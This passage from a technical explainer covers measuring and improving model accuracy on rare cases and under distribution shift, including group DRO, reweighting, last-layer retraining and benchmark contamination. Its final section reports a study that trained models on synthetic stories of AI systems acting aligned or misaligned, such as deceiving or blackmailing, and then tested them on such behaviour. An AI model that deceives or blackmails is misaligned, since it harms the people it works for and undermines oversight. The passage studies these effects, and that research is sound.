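The margin of error is 1.5 percentage points for the average and 11 for the rare group, whose true accuracy could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. Reducing the rare group's margin to 5 points would take about 250 rare cases. If rare cases make up 5% of the data, a random test set would need about 5,000 examples to include that many, so it usually takes less work to collect rare cases deliberately and report each group separately.

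When a test has many small groups, the lowest group score tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on its worst group. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups and the test has 50 cases from each, the lowest score will typically be about 71% by chance alone.

### Choosing between models

Developers often train several models and keep the one with the highest average accuracy on validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. Suppose a second model gets right 96% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones. Its average is lower, at 93.7%, so the developers would choose the first model, although the second gets two and a half times as many rare cases right. With these proportions, one point of accuracy on the common cases counts as much as 19 points on the rare ones.

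Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy avoids this, but only if the validation data contain enough rare cases. With only 50 rare cases, a model whose true accuracy on them is 30% can score below one whose true accuracy is 20%. The highest score among many models is probably also partly luck, so the chosen model's accuracy should be measured on a separate test set.

Developers cannot use unfamiliar cases to choose a model if nobody has data yet from the setting those cases come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) therefore regard a training method for unseen settings as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing between models.

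### Finding out which examples made the difference

Researchers can find out which training examples contribute to a model's score on rare cases by removing one kind of example and retraining, as Misra and Mahowald did with a grammatical construction and Sun and colleagues with strong cyclones. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing the same number of examples at random, examples of that kind contributed something the remaining data could not replace. If accuracy doesn't fall, they may still have been useful, because the model may be able to learn the same thing from another kind of example. Researchers also have to find every example of the kind they are removing, which is hard in a large collection of web text or images.

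Injecting invented examples into the training data avoids the search. Huang and colleagues knew exactly how often their invented tasks occurred and could be sure that the tasks appeared nowhere else in the training data. An injection experiment can show that a certain number of examples is enough for a particular model and data mix, but it can't show that an ability the model already has came from similar examples. Invented tasks may also be easier or harder to learn than natural ones.

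Researchers can also vary the share of one kind of example to find the threshold at which the model's behaviour changes. If the dataset stays the same size, raising the share adds more of those examples and leaves fewer of the others. A second series of runs can separate these effects by keeping the number of those examples fixed while changing the amount of other data. The threshold also depends on the test, as it did for Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on insecure code.

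### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A model may do better on unfamiliar images simply because it is a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first.

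They therefore compare each model with what its standard accuracy would predict. For a model f, its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models typically reach at that standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% get 80%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4.

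Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models trained on ImageNet in the usual way, then applied it to 204 models. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did little or nothing to improve it under natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Only training on more diverse data helped with several shifts, and it did not help reliably. On one of the natural shifts, some models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while a model trained on 300 million images from another source had −0.23 points.

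A technique can raise effective robustness and still lower a model's accuracy on shifted inputs. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But in one widely used architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models had lost so much accuracy on the standard test that their low scores on the changed frames still exceeded those predicted from their standard scores. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and recommend that a technique improve both measures.

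### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if a model's accuracy on data like its training data predicts its accuracy on OOD data well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

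R² measures how closely the models fit the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.996 for a remake of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where models were scored on their accuracy in the worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data generally moved it along the line but not off it. Models were usually less accurate on OOD data, but by a predictable amount.

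Exceptions included images with added random noise and tumour slides from a new hospital, neither of which followed a clear line. On wildlife photos from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.881) and models trained from scratch followed another (R² = 0.536).

Label errors can even reverse the relationship between performance on the training distribution and performance on OOD data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained models on digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the training distribution also did better on OOD data. This relationship became negative when many labels were wrong and training continued until the models had fitted them. Stopping earlier restored the positive relationship.

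When the line holds, it can also help estimate accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a method by Baek and colleagues that measures how often pairs of networks agree with each other, because agreement follows the same line as accuracy. With a strong shortcut in the data, however, both relationships bend into a moon shape and agreement lies above the line for accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement could be too optimistic. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, likewise finds that current methods fail when the test groups differ in a strong shortcut, though they work considerably better on groups without one.

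### Groups for which the line fails

Models that are more accurate on in-distribution data are usually more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon in practice, because if better models relied more on shortcuts, they should do worse on OOD data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that average OOD accuracy can hide large groups of test examples on which better models do worse.

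The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution (OOD) examples each model got right. They then used a search procedure, OODSelect, to look for the subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy correlated most negatively with their accuracy on the training distribution. They used some models for the search and others to check the result. The table gives the largest subsets they reported with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

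| OOD test data | Examples in subset | Approximate share of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 55,000 | 75% |
| Online comments, labelled toxic or not | 25,000 | 50% |
| Tumour slides, first new hospital | 35,000 | 25% |
| Tumour slides, second new hospital | 60,000 | 40% |
| Photos from a different object collection (VLCS) | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photos from a new location | 1,500 | 25% |
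| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across the whole test and −0.60 in the subset. Accuracy can fall in a subset this large while the average rises, provided it rises enough on the remaining cases. For example, if a better model loses 2 percentage points of accuracy on 75% of patients and gains 10 on the other 25%, its average accuracy rises by 1 point.

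Random subsets still showed the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just finding difficult or mislabelled cases. The pattern was weaker but still present when the models used for checking had different architectures from those used in the search. Choosing the images least similar to the training data did not find these subsets.

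However, the search was designed to find negative correlations, and the final check used new models on the same test examples. For the method to help with a future patient, someone would have to know what the patients in the subset have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues found some clues in the X-ray records. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, occurred in 68% of the subset and 61% of all patients, but this difference is too small to identify who is at risk. When they asked vision and language models to describe the subsets of ordinary photos, the descriptions were too inconsistent to rely on.

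In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, because they describe a tendency across hundreds or thousands of models, and with a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on the training distribution accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the positive correlation was often an artefact of averaging, but in the final version they wrote that it "can be" one.

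Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, challenge the assumption that a lower OOD score shows that a question-answering model uses a shortcut. They compare OOD results with shortcuts that the models are known to use. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, since two models can behave identically for different reasons. But they judge that none of four common families of methods for examining those workings yet meets all their standards of reliability.

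### Benchmarks then and now

Several of these datasets come from two benchmark collections released in 2020: WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, and DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. DomainBed provided a common framework for testing nine training methods and three rules for choosing a model on seven datasets, each with several settings. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and selection rules, which made their results hard to compare. Under the same conditions, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

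Salaudeen and colleagues still describe WILDS and DomainBed as the main benchmarks for this kind of generalisation, and have released their subsets as additional tests. But many current models start from pretrained weights, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's definition of an unseen setting does not address what models have already learned in pretraining. For large language models, researchers often write new test material instead, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, or keep some of it unpublished, as ARC Prize does.

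### Sketches that were already in the training data

CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns to match images with captions, seemed to overcome the shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied. Models trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on drawings of the same objects, but CLIP does much better without training on ImageNet. However, its training images come from the web, where drawings are common.

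In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in a standard test, compared with 0.04% of them for ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION got up to 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

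That comparison alone doesn't show that the duplicates helped, because common subjects may be both easier and more likely to have duplicates. The researchers therefore removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photo was, which eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After they retrained the model, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 31 points, and close copies explained only a small part of its advantage.

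Many drawings stayed in the training set because they did not closely resemble a test sketch. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, for example, sketches of cats could remain. A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes this overlap in style from overlap in individual images. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from drawings, paintings and other renditions. At least 7.9% of a version of LAION without duplicates consisted of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. At least 6.4% of the images in the dataset from the first study, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

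They then trained CLIP on 57 million images classified as natural. It did markedly worse on renditions, so much of the original model's success depended on having trained on other images in the same style. The researchers set the classifier so that 98% of the images it accepted would be natural, which means around a million of the 57 million could still be something else. Any renditions among them would raise the model's score on renditions above its true out-of-distribution performance. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of natural images and renditions, and found that training on one kind gave some ability on the other.

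Drawings made up a small share of CLIP's training data but numbered in the millions, so the test did not involve rare examples if rarity is judged by absolute number.

### New materials that were not new to the model

A test can also be easy even when researchers have removed the whole category from the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which models had to predict properties of materials from a group absent from training. In some, the training data contained no compounds of a particular element. The main property was formation energy, which indicates how stable a compound is.

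In one large database, a graph neural network achieved an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests in which an element was missing from the training data. R² measures prediction accuracy, and 1 means no error. A simpler model built from decision trees did so on 68%. Both models received each element's general chemical attributes, such as its position in the periodic table, so they could treat a missing element as similar to its neighbours. A language model that treated each element's name as a separate token did worst on most of these tests.

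Li and colleagues compared where the test and training materials lay in the models' internal representations. When they left magnesium compounds out of training on one database, 76% of those compounds still lay in regions well covered by the training materials. When they left out oxygen compounds, 87% lay outside the well-covered regions, and R² for these was close to zero. Another test, on materials with five or more elements, had served as evidence that large models gain new abilities to generalise. But 92% of its materials lay in well-covered regions, so the models were mostly interpolating between familiar cases.

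More training data improves predictions on some unfamiliar materials but worsens them on others. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, the average error grew about fivefold when the number of training materials without hydrogen rose from 10,000 to a million, because the model increasingly overestimated the compounds' formation energy. A benchmark made mostly of easier tests, such as the first, would therefore overstate the benefit of larger datasets.

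Coverage is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since errors were small for some materials in sparse regions. The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation also depends on the model's representation and on a threshold that the researchers chose, so the same test may require interpolation from one model and extrapolation from another. A model with a large average error can still rank materials fairly well. For oxygen compounds, the graph network's predictions were systematically too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values.

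### Variation between training runs

Models that are equally accurate on familiar cases can score very differently even on a well-chosen test of unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks on the tumour slides, using several random seeds. Among models that scored about 95% on the hospitals used in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Considerable variation remained after they averaged the results for each type of model over ten runs, so the seeds were not the only cause. Stronger alterations to the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

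Testing on more slides would make each model's score more precise but would not reduce the differences between models. Researchers therefore need repeated training runs as well as enough test cases, and a removal or injection experiment needs repeated runs both with and without the change. If half of all runs produce a model that learns the intended rule and half produce one that learns a shortcut, three runs will all give the same result 25% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2% of the time.

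The average over training runs can mislead too. If half the runs score 100% on counterexamples and half score 0%, the average is 50%, though no run scored near that. Qin and colleagues' models split roughly this way when they learned to form questions. Reporting each run separately reveals the split, but a hospital that uses one of the models still has to test that model.

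## Training methods that give rare cases more influence

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare examples have little influence on what a network learns. Developers can increase that influence by making the existing rare examples count for more or by adding new ones. These methods differ in how much developers must know in advance about the rare cases and in how much accuracy the network loses on common ones.

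### Oversampling and reweighting

If developers know which group each training example belongs to, they can oversample the rare groups, using their examples more often, or multiply the loss on those examples by a larger number. The usual multiplier is q/p, where p is the group's share of the training data and q is the share it should have. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photos, of which only 56 (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. For this group to count as much as each of the other three, q would be 25% and the multiplier about 21.

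Such multipliers can stop having any effect if training continues for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photos of each, and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the multipliers strongly affected how many test photos the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect on that number. For an average test photo, 82% of the 17 multiplier settings led to the same label, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random seed.

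The effect fades because a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to get one group wrong in order to get another right. Suppose it classifies an example correctly by a margin m. When m is large, the usual loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A multiplier of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when margins are around 5, but would hardly matter if they reached 500. Margins can keep growing because, even after a network classifies every example correctly, training can lower the loss further by enlarging the network's weights. For linear classifiers, earlier theory shows that training approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their multipliers. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting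 for deep learning*, give a formal account of how multipliers lose influence in deep networks. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that their influence fades.

The multipliers' effect can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the most extreme multipliers took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. Stopping early therefore preserves some of the effect, and so does a penalty on large weights, because it limits how far the margins can grow. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and did not preserve the effect. With early stopping or a penalty, a rare group's influence also depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty,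 so developers can't calculate the right multiplier from frequencies alone.

Discarding common examples did have a lasting effect on the networks' predictions, but it wastes data. Balancing Waterbirds this way would leave only 224 photos.

### Group DRO

A fixed multiplier depends on a group's size, but the smallest group is not always the one that a network finds hardest. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use it to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With batches that contain every group, the algorithm works as follows:

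1. Give every group the same weight at the start.
2. Calculate each group's average loss on the current batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network on the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by its group's weight, and return to step 2.

The table shows one update with η = 0.5 and invented losses.

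| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(η × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.42 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.59. Once their loss falls below another group's, that group's weight starts to catch up.

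Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed multipliers when a network can fit every training example. All the training losses are then close to zero, so no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a much stronger penalty on large weights, or with early stopping. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test photos, in per cent.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
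|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation lowered accuracy on the rare groups under ordinary training and raised it under group DRO. A network that cannot fit every example has to make errors somewhere. Under ordinary training, they fall mostly on the smallest groups, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO gives those errors more weight in the loss, so more of the errors fall on common groups. Average accuracy stayed above 91% in every case, even when worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The strong penalty did not help BERT on MNLI, but with early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 66.0% to 77.7%.

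Small groups can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, this gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where n is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 examples) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498 examples). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

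When tuned in the same way as group DRO, fixed reweighting did nearly as well on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and somewhat worse on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MNLI it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that the method can also overfit small groups. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, even when training cannot reduce that loss, so a group with many wrong labels could keep a high weight for no benefit. Regret-based training avoids this problem in principle by comparing each result with the best possible one.

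### Retraining only the last layer

The early layers of a classifier turn an input into features, and the last layer combines them into an answer. A network that relies on a shortcut may still represent the right features but give them too little weight in its last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photos and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

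Their method needs a small dataset with equal numbers from each group:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on the balanced data, with a penalty that encourages it to use few features.

They took the balanced data from the validation set, keeping all of the smallest group and the same number of examples from each other group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI. Reusing the original training data for step 3 worked less well, perhaps because the network had already memorised the rare examples in it. Nguyen avoids this by splitting the training data in two and using one part to train the features and the other to train the last layer.

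Training a new last layer fails if the layer before it lacks the necessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer could not identify the vehicle reliably. The counterexamples had evidently affected which features the network learned, even though they were too rare to stop it relying on the digit.

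Networks can also represent a feature in an early layer and discard it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore train the new classifier on selected features from every layer. They report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Retraining the whole network sometimes works much better than retraining only the last layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge objects by texture, and one standard network went by shape in only 21% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34%, and training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

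### Finding rare cases without group labels

Labelling every training example by group is expensive. *Just Train Twice* instead uses a network's own mistakes to find examples that need more weight. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
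3. Train a new network on all the data, repeating each listed example a chosen number of times per epoch.

If the first network trained for too long, it would fit every training example and the list of its errors would be empty. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. When Liu and colleagues replaced each listed photo with another from the same group, accuracy changed by less than a point, so the mixture of groups mattered more than the particular photos.

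Developers still need group labels for a validation set to choose the number of epochs and repetitions, which strongly affect the result. When the researchers chose these settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% when they chose by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the method did as well with 119 validation photos as with the full set, but with half as many its worst-group accuracy was only 76.0%.

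In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) train a weak model for five epochs and check after each one which training examples it gets right. They call an example "forgettable" if the model never gets it right, or gets it right at one check and wrong at a later one. They then fine-tune a stronger model on the full dataset for three epochs, and on the forgettable examples alone for three more at a lower learning rate.

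One of the weak models ignored word order, so it tended to fail on pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. Among the 63,390 MNLI pairs that were forgettable for this model, entailment pairs shared fewer words on average than other pairs, whereas in MNLI as a whole they share more.

The second round of fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of random pairs raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The method also helped a stronger model. XLNet, which is larger and newer than BERT, improved on HANS from 76.1% to 83.1%.

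Before the extra training, BERT could already separate most entailment pairs in HANS from non-entailment pairs, but it gave entailment such high probabilities that the usual threshold of 50% was far too low. Fine-tuning on the forgettable pairs brought the best threshold close to 50%. Part of the gain therefore came from making better use of what BERT had already learned, as with last-layer retraining.

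The common examples remain necessary. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only on the pairs that were forgettable for BERT itself, it scored 49.6% on MNLI, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random pairs. The weak model must also rely on the shortcut that developers want to remove. Forgettable pairs from the model that ignored word order did not improve accuracy on several other difficult tests. One of these tests contains pairs that a model cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy on it rose from 76.5% to 78.0% when the forgettable pairs came from a weak model given only the hypothesis.

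### When there are too few counterexamples

Giving a few rare examples more weight does not add variety. Developers can write new counterexamples, as Min and colleagues did by swapping subjects and objects, but they have to know which shortcut the model uses and how to contradict it. They also find it hard to predict how many counterexamples they will need.

Multi-task learning instead trains one model on several related datasets at once. Tu and colleagues gave each dataset its own last layer and added up the average losses. For MNLI, they added SNLI, which is another inference dataset, along with QQP and PAWS. For QQP, they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS. In each case they left out the difficult test set for the task they were trying to improve. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

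| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | one task | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-base | several tasks | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | one task | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | several tasks | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

Both models improved on PAWS by more than 9 points, but only BERT improved on HANS. RoBERTa's broader pretraining may already have let it learn from the counterexamples in MNLI. BERT's gain was almost entirely on the kind of HANS pair most common among those counterexamples, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the two less common kinds, accuracy rose by 2.8 and 0.4 points.

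The extra datasets seem to have helped mainly by making the counterexamples already in the target dataset more useful. Removing the 228 counterexamples from QQP had eliminated most of the gain on PAWS. Tu and colleagues also removed 727 counterexamples from MNLI when it served as an extra dataset for QQP. Accuracy on PAWS fell to 44.3%, about the same as when they removed 727 random pairs (45.0%). Multi-task learning therefore needs some counterexamples in the target dataset, but developers do not have to identify them.

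### What the methods require and cost

Each row below compares a method with ordinary training in the same study. All figures are percentages, and those for Waterbirds are worst-group and average accuracy.

| Method | What developers need | Rare cases | Common cases or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reweighting | the group of every training example | Waterbirds: 63.7 → 88.0 | 97.0 → 95.1 |
| Group DRO | the group of every training example | Waterbirds: 63.7 → 91.4 | 97.0 → 93.5 |
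| Last-layer retraining | a small dataset with group labels | Waterbirds: 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Just Train Twice | group labels for validation | Waterbirds: 72.6 → 86.7 | 97.3 → 93.3 |
| Forgettable examples | a weak model that uses the shortcut | HANS: 62.9 → 70.5 | MNLI: 84.4 → 83.1 |
| Multi-task learning | related datasets with labels | HANS: 62.5 → 68.2 | MNLI: 84.5 → 83.7 |
| New counterexamples | knowledge of the shortcut | misleading HANS pairs: 28 → 73 | MNLI: unchanged at 84 |

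Group DRO can make more errors overall than ordinary training if each group is as common in deployment as it was in training. Among 1,000 birds in the training proportions, about 12 are waterbirds on land. Group DRO would classify about three more of these correctly than ordinary training, but it would make about 35 more errors overall. It is worth using if the rare group will be more common in deployment, or if errors on that group matter more than other errors.

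Small differences between these methods are not reliable evidence that one is better. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under ordinary training ranged from 63.7% to 74.9% across the three studies, which is more than the gap between group DRO and Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues list group DRO scores for Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI that are identical to the original ones, so they do not appear to be independent replications. A simpler method, ordinary training on a balanced subset, also comes close, with a score of 89.1% on Waterbirds cited by Kirichenko and colleagues.

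These experiments used ResNet-50 for images and mostly BERT for text, so they do not show how much the methods would help current models. The 2025 replication supports the finding that the effect of multipliers fades, but it examined the balance between whole classes and did not cover group DRO, last-layer retraining or Just Train Twice.

### Adding missing situations before post-training

Giving rare examples more weight cannot help with a situation that never occurs in the training data. For a language model, developers can write synthetic documents about such situations and train on them during midtraining, before post-training begins. To do this, they have to anticipate the situations and decide how the model should behave in each.

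In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of this approach on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The documents came from Tice and colleagues and included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots in which an AI system faces a choice, such as whether to report a flaw in another system's code. Tice and colleagues had found that stories about well-behaved AI systems made models more aligned and stories about badly behaved ones made them less aligned.

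The researchers started from one pretrained model and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI system chose the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which it chose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents. The three versions scored similarly on science and programming tests, so the documents did not obviously reduce general ability.

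| Test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to create the documents | clear: aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five |
| Tests in which the model acts as an agent, including impossible programming tasks | no significant difference on average |

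The kind of document mattered on two of the chat tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the version without documents. They may have benefited simply from reading about alignment, whichever choice the AI system in the story made.

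According to OpenAI's summary, the effects tended to disappear after reasoning post-training. But the multiple-choice results still showed a gap, so that training did not erase everything the model had learned from the documents. Results also seem to have depended on how closely a test resembled the documents. On every chat test except blackmail, scores improved during reinforcement learning by more than they differed between the kinds of document.

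The researchers have no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes led to better behaviour. They suggest that reading about failures might make it easier for a model to learn to avoid them during reinforcement learning. They compare this with earlier findings that undesirable training data can be useful when put in the right context, for example by inoculation prompting.

The experiment covered one model and one kind of document, so it does not rule out other versions of the method. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that demonstrations of good behaviour might work better than stories about it, and that documents added earlier, during pretraining, might have a more lasting effect.
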